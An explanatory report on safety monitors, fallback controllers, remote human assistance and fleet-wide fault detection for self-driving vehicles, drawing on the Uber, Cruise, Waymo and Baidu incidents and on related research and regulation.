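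The researchers then degraded the test images. With the heaviest random noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images, because it relies on the detector's internal values, which the noise also disrupts. The OOD monitor makes a crude check on the raw image, so it keeps working when the detector fails, and it rejected every noisy image. In the thickest fog, it let through errors on only 1.2% of images, but it also rejected many images that the detector had read correctly, which made up 66.6% of the total.

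### The 2018 Uber crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle that Uber had fitted with a developmental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and an operator sat in the driver's seat, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

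According to the investigators' report, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, the automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive adds that the system did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that its label for her kept changing. *Blind Spot* recounts that the software reset its tracking with each new label, discarding the earlier positions that would have shown her moving towards the car's lane.

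Herzberg was partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a stationary obstacle and planned to steer around her. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan, which had not accounted for movement. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at about 40 mph (64 km/h). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* explains that a feature called "action suppression" then delayed any planned braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

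The car was travelling at 40 mph and had about 21.5 metres left when the system recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, firm braking of 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 16 km/h. With the same braking after that one-second delay, only 3.6 metres would have remained and the car would have hit her at about 59 km/h. Pedestrians usually survive an impact at the lower speed, but one at the higher speed is often fatal.

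The delay made sense only if the operator was ready to brake, but she was watching a video on a phone. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut back to one safety driver per vehicle less than five months earlier, and its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At that speed, the car would travel over 70 metres in four seconds, about three times the distance it needed to stop. The estimate is Uber's own, but it is plausible given the 5.6 seconds of tracking.

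A consistency monitor would have had plenty of evidence to use. The repeated label changes were themselves a warning, and the object's position changed steadily in one direction throughout. A vehicle should brake the same way for a pedestrian, a bicycle or an unidentified object moving into its lane at walking pace, so it should keep the object's motion history when the label changes.

### The officer behind the traffic

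Waymo's recall 26E087 involves a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. An officer signalled a Waymo vehicle to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the vehicle moved in and collided with another vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle. TecnoAndroid infers that the system kept no record of the gesture once the officer was out of sight, which fits the sequence of events.

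Most of the checks described so far would not have helped. Nothing in the reports suggests that the camera and lidar disagreed or that any hardware had failed, and the intersection appeared clear. The vehicle needed a rule that took its earlier state into account. After a signal to stop, it should stay stopped until an officer waves it on, or until its sensors have a clear view of the officer's position and nobody is there. Under this rule, the vehicle would not start moving just because a lorry had blocked its view of the officer.

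Such a rule could leave a vehicle waiting for an officer who has left, so the rule also needs a time limit, after which the vehicle asks its remote staff. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo began sending out new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall. The recall appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

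### A simple controller in reserve

Detecting a problem achieves little if the response is too weak. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that its vehicles might slow down without stopping after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

One well-established way to guarantee an adequate response is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues published in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. It has three parts. A complex controller does the normal work and may contain machine learning that nobody can fully verify. A simple controller can do much less, perhaps only brake and hold the lane, but engineers can check it thoroughly. A switching rule decides which of them is in charge:

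$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{complex}} & \text{if } f(x, u_{\text{complex}}) \in R \\ u_{\text{simple}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings, $u$ is the command that goes to the steering and brakes, and $f$ predicts the state one step later. $R$ is the set of states from which the simple controller can still reach safety. The complex controller may issue any command, as long as the simple one could take over afterwards. Switching after the vehicle had left $R$ would be too late.

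Engineers test whether a state belongs to $R$ with a reachability check, which works out everywhere that other road users could be over the next few seconds. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian stands at the kerb 25 metres ahead. She is 3 metres from the car's path and could reach it within a second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 20.2 metres to stop, so its state is still in $R$. If it continues at the same speed for half a second, only 18.1 metres remain, which is too little to stop in, and the pedestrian could reach its path before it had passed. The check therefore rejects the command to continue, even though nobody has stepped into the road. A car travelling at 40 km/h could continue, because after the same half-second it would need 13.6 metres to stop and have 19.4 metres left.

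Engineers restrict the check to behaviour they consider reasonably foreseeable, so the guarantee holds only for that behaviour. If the check had to cover the possibility of any pedestrian sprinting into the road at any moment, a car could hardly use a city street at normal speed.

Simplex also has a deeper weakness when used for driving. Its original uses involved quantities that instruments can measure directly, such as speed or angle, but in a car both controllers depend on perception. If they share the same perception software and it misses a pedestrian, even a perfectly verified braking controller will not brake for that person.

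Aslam and colleagues use a second perception path that involves no machine learning. It clusters lidar points and classifies the clusters by fixed geometric rules, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. An anomaly monitor checks the camera images and is meant to switch the car to this path when it detects something unlike the training data. The car can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

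In their test, a person lay down in the road in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, triggered an emergency stop and recorded the scene. After the team retrained the model on the recording, it recognised the person, and the monitor no longer flagged the scene or triggered a stop. The ordinary planner must then avoid the person, but the paper does not report whether it does. Recognising a scene after training on a recording of it is also weak evidence that the model would recognise a different person lying in a road.

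The tests were qualitative, with no detection or false-alarm rates. They also did not include the switch to the simple perception path, which is the most important part of the design. A person lying down may not resemble an upright cylinder, so the simple rules could fail on the same scene that caused the switch.

### Commands that are safe but wrong

A vehicle can avoid collisions and still drive where it should not. The Straits Times reports that Waymo issued a second recall because its vehicles could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them, although Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries. A monitor that checks only distances to other objects would not detect this error.

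*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the Simplex idea to this kind of error. Its simulated vehicle has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. Before the vehicle executes a high-level command, a monitor simulates the next few steps and checks whether the vehicle will stay clear of collisions and the road edge, and whether it can still complete the trip. If either check fails at any step, a fallback controller keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

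The researchers corrupted the planner's commands so that it skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted its budget, and ran each method 108 times. Without a monitor, the vehicle completed 44% of its trips. A standard Simplex monitor, which checked only for collisions, detected none of the faulty commands, and the vehicle again completed 44% of its trips. The new monitor detected 59% of the faults, and the vehicle completed 73% of its trips. The new monitor also cut the share of runs that entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%.

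Looking ahead was essential. A monitor that checked only whether the vehicle was breaking a mission rule at that moment detected 41% of the faults, but the vehicle completed no more trips than it did without a monitor. The monitor often intervened too late to save the trip. Reducing how far the new monitor looked ahead from four steps to one cut the share of trips completed from 72% to 52% and roughly tripled the use of the fallback. Looking more than four steps ahead hardly improved the result.

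The monitor also rejected some good commands. In runs without faults, the false-rejection rate was 1% when the monitor looked one step ahead, 8% at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. There is no obvious reason for the rate to rise and then fall, so the differences may come from a small number of runs. All these results come from a simplified highway simulator in which the monitor knows exactly where the restricted areas are, whereas a real vehicle first has to recognise a closed lane from cones and signs.

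Thirty of the runs with the new monitor failed. In all 30, the fallback had taken over but could not prevent the failure, and in 24 the vehicle also violated a basic driving-safety limit. Detection was late or absent in only nine. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures, probably because a vehicle that can only slow down and keep its lane has few options on a crowded road. To avoid most of these failures, the vehicle needed a better fallback rather than a better monitor.

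### Slowing down, stopping and pulling over

A fallback can have several levels. In a degraded mode, the vehicle keeps driving under tighter limits, such as avoiding lane changes towards the side where a camera has failed or halving its speed in heavy spray. Halving the speed cuts braking distance to a quarter, because braking distance depends on the square of speed. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 4 metres from 25 km/h.

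If even restricted driving is too risky, the vehicle carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that takes it to a minimal risk condition. Stopping at once in the lane requires the least from a system that may be failing, but it can leave the vehicle just beyond a bend, on a level crossing or across the exit of a fire station. Pulling over clears the lane, but to do it safely the vehicle has to confirm that the space it will move through is empty, using perception that may be faulty.

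Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, had programmed its taxis to pull over after certain minor collisions. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before it stopped with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

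Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had hired to investigate. Exponent found that the system had mistaken a frontal collision for an impact on the taxi's side, after which clearing the lane can be sensible. One of the taxi's cameras still showed the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A pedestrian had disappeared directly in front of the taxi at the moment of a collision, and the system did not keep the taxi where it was in response.

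In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a taxi would remain stationary after a similar crash. The company estimated that, without the change, such a collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing alone would be unlikely to reveal a fault that rare. A review of the manoeuvre's assumptions might have found it, because moving a vehicle while someone is under it is dangerous however rarely it happens.

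### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began to meet officials. Quinn Emanuel found that they intended to rely on a video of the whole event to inform the officials. In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and the staff did not mention the pullover or the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

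California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the pullover from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise denied withholding the video but soon stopped driverless service nationwide.

The state's utilities commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty on Cruise. In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had been spending well over a billion dollars a year. Losing its permits did the company far more harm, and General Motors stopped funding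 the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The software fault on its own would probably have led to a recall and perhaps a temporary restriction. By leaving out the pullover, Cruise also gave officials a reason to doubt everything else it told them. The omission was a safety problem too, because the pullover was the part of the event that any other vehicle with the same software could repeat.

### False alarms and missed hazards

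Uber delayed braking because false alarms are dangerous too. A taxi that brakes hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision or throw a standing passenger, and one that stops in its lane may block an ambulance. A vehicle should respond to an alarm when the expected harm of ignoring it is greater than the expected harm of responding. If $p$ is the probability that the alarm is real, $C_m$ the harm from a missed hazard and $C_f$ the harm from a needless stop, and if stopping would fully prevent the harm, then stopping is right when

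$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 0.1%, even if the alarm is almost certainly false.

The best policy changes once the vehicle has more than two options. In this example, all the numbers are invented. They include the same figures as for the OOD detector on a million frames, but with real hazards in place of unfamiliar frames, so the monitor catches 95 of 100 hazards and raises 49,995 false alarms. A needless hard stop counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed hazard as 1,000. Slowing down causes 0.05 units of harm when there is no hazard and removes 80% of the harm when there is one. A second check, which runs while the vehicle slows, confirms 90% of the real hazards and 1% of the false alarms.

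| Response to an alarm | Harm from hazards | Harm from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Stop hard | 5,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| Slow down | 24,000 | 2,500 | 26,500 |
| Slow down, then stop hard if the second check confirms | 6,900 | 3,000 | 9,900 |

Slowing first is much better than either extreme because it does little harm if the alarm is false and gives the second check time to work. The last row assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If both use the same camera and glare causes errors in both at once, the second check will confirm many more of the false alarms. In the worst case it confirms them all, and the total rises to about 59,000, slightly worse than stopping hard every time.

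The figures also depend on the road. If a needless hard stop does 3 units of harm instead of 1, as it might on a motorway, stopping at every alarm does about 155,000 units of harm, which is worse than ignoring the monitor. The two policies do equal harm when a needless stop does 1.9 units. A single alarm threshold for all roads will therefore cause too many stops on some roads and too few on others.

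The same arithmetic shows when each additional monitor is worth using. In the runway experiment, the out-of-model-scope monitor alone rejected about 1.7 correct answers for every error it caught, so it was worth using if a missed error did at least 1.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught errors on a further 2.3% of images and rejected correct answers on a further 10.8%, which is 4.7 correct answers rejected for each extra error caught. For a landing aircraft, a wrong runway position could easily be hundreds of times worse than a discarded image, if the pilot or another instrument can take over while the system has no answer.

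## When does remote human help work, and when does it fail?

A driverless vehicle that has stopped safely may not be able to work out how to continue, so it requests help from a person. Remote assistance works if the vehicle can wait and somebody is free to look at its camera images. It fails if the person gives a wrong answer that the vehicle cannot check, or if so many vehicles request help at once that the answers come too late. Waymo had both kinds of failure within a month.

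### From the question to the answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies. His office published their replies in one document, which opens with Aurora's letter (Aurora, 2026). In its letter, Waymo describes how it handles a request for help. When the automated driving system meets something ambiguous, it sends a question, and Waymo's system passes it to a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene, answers or suggests a path, and returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from another vehicle. Agents do not watch any particular vehicle between requests.

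Waymo says its automated driving system (ADS) checks a remote agent's advice against what its sensors detect before acting on it. In one case Waymo filmed, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. According to Waymo, the ADS resolves the vast majority of these situations itself before an agent answers, because it also requests help when it could continue without it.

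According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The median time for a signal to travel one way between vehicle and agent was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, which adds about 0.2 seconds to a round trip. The whole exchange takes seconds on average, so most of the delay comes from finding a free agent and giving that person time to look at the scene.

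### Advice, suggested paths and remote driving

Companies use the term "remote assistance" for several kinds of help. In the simplest kind, a remote agent answers a question, such as whether a passenger has left the car. An agent can also suggest a path or approve one that the vehicle proposes, while the ADS still steers and brakes. Motional gives the example of two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area.

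In remote driving, a person controls the vehicle's movement directly. Tesla allows this as a last resort. Its operators can take over only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stuck in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph at a fixed steering angle. Waymo told Markey in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

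Latency matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a remote driver sees the car about 1.3 metres behind its true position at 10 mph (16 km/h), and about 4.2 metres behind at 50 km/h. The same delay does no harm when a person is advising a stationary car whether a road is closed.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, compares the replies. The table combines the report's latency figures with details from the letters.

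| Company | Where agents work | One-way latency (ms) | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, worst case 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
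| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | No |

Markey's office found that no company would disclose how often its vehicles need help. It also found that Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driving licence. Latency varied widely, and no federal standard defines what is acceptable. Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office doubted this because of a case involving a school bus.

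The companies' main defence is that agents advise and the ADS drives. Aurora said its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo cited a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which checked Waymo's training and whether its agents were only giving advice. Waymo also said its overseas agents hold local licences and learn US road rules, and that only US staff handle collisions and other complex events.

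The companies have a weaker case for keeping secret how often their vehicles request help. Nobody outside a company can judge whether it has enough agents without knowing how many requests its vehicles have to wait on, especially at the busiest times. Waymo called the raw number immaterial, since its vehicles resolve most questions unaided, and said disclosure would help competitors. May Mobility said companies' figures are not comparable. These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by their figures.

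Waymo's published totals give only a loose upper limit on how often remote agents answer requests from its cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Assuming each request takes 40 seconds, they could answer at most about 1.06 million a week. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, so the limit is about one answer every four miles, and the true rate could be far lower.

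### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus. The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a car behind the taxi followed, but there was no crash.

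Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier. This time the taxi acted correctly until it received the agent's wrong answer. When the NTSB published its preliminary account in March, it had not determined why the agent said no. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or had seen outdated images because of latency. Neither seems a good explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second would not hide signals that stayed on throughout the stop. The case shows that hiring agents in the United States is not enough to prevent such errors, though one case cannot show that overseas agents are just as reliable.

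The case also shows a weakness in the companies' defence, because an ADS's ability to refuse advice gives the least protection when the system most needs help. An ADS can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But it requests help with whether a bus has its signals on because its own evidence is unclear, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

Whether an answer needs a second check should therefore depend on the harm it could do if wrong. A wrong "yes" would have made the taxi wait briefly, but the wrong "no" sent it past a bus that was loading children. Waymo could accept "yes" from one agent but require two agents to agree on "no". If an agent wrongly answers "no" once in 200 cases, two agents working independently would both do so once in 40,000. To keep their errors independent, the second agent should see a different camera view or a later image. The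 ADS could also stay stopped while its own software detects an extended stop arm.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes also ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. The confirmations had worked in smaller power cuts. On the day of the fire, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

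Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California's utilities commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, without notable trouble for the cars. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests for remote help rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and some cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

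Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, up to 64 stops, someone retrieved the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

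The city's experience was worse than those percentages suggest. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and came upon a disabled Waymo. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. A dispatcher who was on hold about that car at 5:45 was still on hold at 5:53. In all, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line.

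City records list 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Stopping new trips does not move a car that is already stuck, and cars returning to a depot still have to cross intersections with dark signals. SFMTA acknowledges it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

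This was partly a failure of operations and partly one of design. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and Waymo was slow to respond to the surge. But Waymo had also designed the cars to wait at an intersection for an answer with no effective time limit. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a system that pauses in a live lane while it waits, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so agents may have had to free particular cars first.

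### How a queue grows

A queue can form suddenly, even in an operation with plenty of spare staff. This example uses assumed rates, since companies do not publish theirs. Seventy agents who take 40 seconds per request can serve 105 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, they send 50 requests a minute, which keeps 33 agents busy on average, and almost no car has to wait.

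Now suppose that a power cut affects 1,000 of the cars, and each of them asks for help after every 5 minutes of driving. Demand jumps to 233 requests a minute, 128 more than the agents can answer. The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If $W$ is the time in minutes from question to answer, an affected car asks once every $5 + W$ minutes and any other car once every $60 + W$ minutes. The wait settles where demand equals capacity:

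$$\frac{1000}{5+W} + \frac{2000}{60+W} = 105$$

The wait works out to about 8.2 minutes, and at any moment 62% of the affected cars are stopped. If all the cars share one pool of agents, the other 2,000 also wait 8 minutes for each answer, although nothing has changed on their streets.

The table compares some remedies under the same assumptions. Waits include the 40 seconds that an agent needs to answer.

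| Policy | Wait in the affected area (minutes) | Wait elsewhere (minutes) | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.2 | 8.2 | 860 |
| Answer cars elsewhere first | 8.9 | 0.7 | 660 |
| Double the agents to 140 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 140 |
| Affected cars ask every 15 minutes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 65 |
| Cars stop waiting after 1 minute | At most 1 | At most 1 | At most 200 |

Answering the other cars first protects the rest of the fleet and delays the affected cars by less than a minute. This would still be a poor rule if an affected car were blocking an ambulance, so agents also need to know which cars are in the way. Doubling the staff would be enough in theory, but all 140 agents would be constantly busy, and any random bunching of requests would create a short queue. Extra agents also take time to call in. Reducing the number of requests helps more than hiring, and Waymo has chosen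 to do this. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts their requests about dark signals. It has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in such requests.

The time limit is a harder choice because almost half of the requests would go unanswered. Those cars would have to follow a default rule, such as treating the signal as a four-way stop and going when the way is clear. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often agents change the car's plan. If they confirm it 999 times in 1,000, a car loses little safety by acting without them and blocks far less traffic. Markey also asked the companies for this proportion, but they did not disclose it.

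What the car should do by default when nobody answers also depends on the question. It should eventually proceed through a dark signal but stay where it is when facing a school bus. If nobody has answered after a minute and the car can't safely continue or stay put, it should look for somewhere to pull over. Ideally, it would pull over before asking, so that a slow answer delays only its own passenger.

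### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and said more than 100 cars had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to open the door because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* adds that some passengers reportedly spent nearly two hours in their cars.

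凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days after the stoppage, attributes it to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The cars' fallback was to stop where they were. The article also mentions several rear-end collisions, although police had said that nobody was hurt. If this explanation is correct, more remote agents would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars had lost contact altogether. In San Francisco, Waymo's agents could still reach the cars but could not keep up with them.

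Stopping in the lane becomes far more dangerous when one network failure makes a hundred cars do it at once, and the same failure can cut off the staff who would help them. The companies that replied to Markey generally said their vehicles would pull over or otherwise reach a safe state by themselves if they lost contact. A convincing test of this would disconnect many vehicles at once on busy roads, where there may not be enough free places for them all to stop.

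San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026. KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos caused an hours-long traffic jam in the Presidio, a large park, and several had to be towed. One car carrying passengers drove over a lit firework. Waymo's changes after the power cut dealt mainly with dark traffic signals, so they would not necessarily help with a crowd, an earthquake or a flood. A broader alarm would track how long cars wait for a response from remote staff, whatever the reason for the request.

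Zoox told Markey that it monitors its agents' workload in real time and can offer fewer rides, call in more agents or move requests to another centre. Offering fewer rides early is easier than recovering stranded cars later. In the example above, 128 unanswered requests pile up in the first minute, so an operator that takes 55 minutes to suspend service, as Waymo did, would act far too late.

### Rules on remote assistance

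China is moving towards the strictest rule on dependence on remote help. According to 凤凰网, a draft national standard completed in June 2026 would require an ADS to use its onboard system to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that the standard would be mandatory for Levels 3 and 4 and was going through approval in July. Later that month, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was again authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months.

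US Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports, and promised a bill on remote agents' location, latency and qualifications. In July, Congressman Kevin Mullin announced a separate bill that would require a hotline staffed 24 hours a day and let local officials ask companies to keep their vehicles out of an emergency area. New Texas rules will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

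California has gone further with a law passed in September 2026 that takes effect on 1 July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists its requirements. Manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. They must send local technicians as soon as they learn of a crash or receive a request for help from an emergency official, and must tell cities immediately about a fleetwide failure that may obstruct traffic or emergency crews. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, but this rule does not mention assistants who only give advice.

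An earlier version of the bill required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ignored how often vehicles request help. The objection is sound, because a fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 agents, while 140 are enough in the queue example even during the power cut. But in San Francisco the shortage was of available agents, not communications capacity, so a company could expand its network as the law requires and still leave its cars waiting at dark signals.

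## How are faults found across a whole fleet?

A remote agent helps one vehicle at a time, so ten agents could each free a taxi that had stopped for the same unusual reason without knowing about the other nine. To find the shared cause, a company has to collect events from the whole fleet, group similar ones, and decide which group needs attention first.

Developers still need to look for faults across the fleet after testing a system before release. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They warn that developers can overlook hazards and that the mix of scenarios can shift after launch, possibly because of the automated vehicles themselves.

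### What the vehicles record

A vehicle's cameras and lidar produce far more data than a mobile network can easily carry, so the vehicle has to select what to keep and send. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a logger for driverless trucks that stores sensor data, the state of the driving system and the truck's performance. After a crash, the logger preserves a predefined set of data so that engineers can reconstruct the event.

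For less dramatic events, engineers rely on triggers. A trigger is a condition under which the vehicle makes a recording. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) builds the definition from two lists. The scene $S$ contains the objects around the vehicle, with their types and positions, and the vehicle state $V$ contains internal signals such as speed. Together they make up the situation, $S \cup V$. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a value in the situation. To find taxis that set off too early beside a school bus, engineers might combine three predicates:

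$$(\text{bus with stop arm out within 20 m}) \wedge (\text{speed} > 1\ \text{m/s}) \wedge (\text{acceleration} > 0)$$

The last one leaves out taxis that are still braking for the bus. The first one fails if the camera software misses the stop arm, as an onboard rule check would. The anomaly monitor that Aslam and colleagues tested has a similar limit, since it starts recording only when it detects an unfamiliar scene.

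Triggers based on simpler signals, such as hard braking, avoid this problem but select many harmless events. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and brakes hard once every 100 miles, the trigger produces 20,000 recordings a week. At two minutes each, watching them all would take 17 people working full time. Checking the rate of hard braking first is more practical. Aurora points out that one hard stop may be good driving, because it may have prevented a crash, but a change from the past rate warrants an investigation.

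### Reports from outside

Companies also hear about faults from people. Waymo (2020) lists employees, riders, the public and suppliers as sources for its Field Safety Program, which handles problems found after a software release. Aurora takes reports from employees, contractors and vendors, and promises not to punish anyone for filing one.

Some outsiders can record faults with their own cameras. In Austin, school buses carry stop-arm cameras, which photograph vehicles that pass while the arms are out, according to the NTSB. The citation is mailed to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a driverless taxi is Waymo, FOX 7 Austin reports in *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The camera can record a violation even if the taxi's software never detected the bus. But this covers only buses with cameras, and mailed citations are slow to arrive.

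Press reports are a poor substitute for systematic records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares media reports of self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The pattern of incidents changed at five points in the mandatory reports, but only two of those changes appeared in the media data.

### Grouping, ranking and authority to act

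How engineers group events affects what they can find. Suppose a fault adds three events a week. In a broad group such as "traffic violations", which normally has 20 events a week, the increase is smaller than the usual random variation of about 4.5. In a group for "moved off while a school bus had its stop arm out", which normally has one, it is a large increase. But very narrow groups, such as a separate one for each city, can spread the events from a single fault so that each group has only a few.

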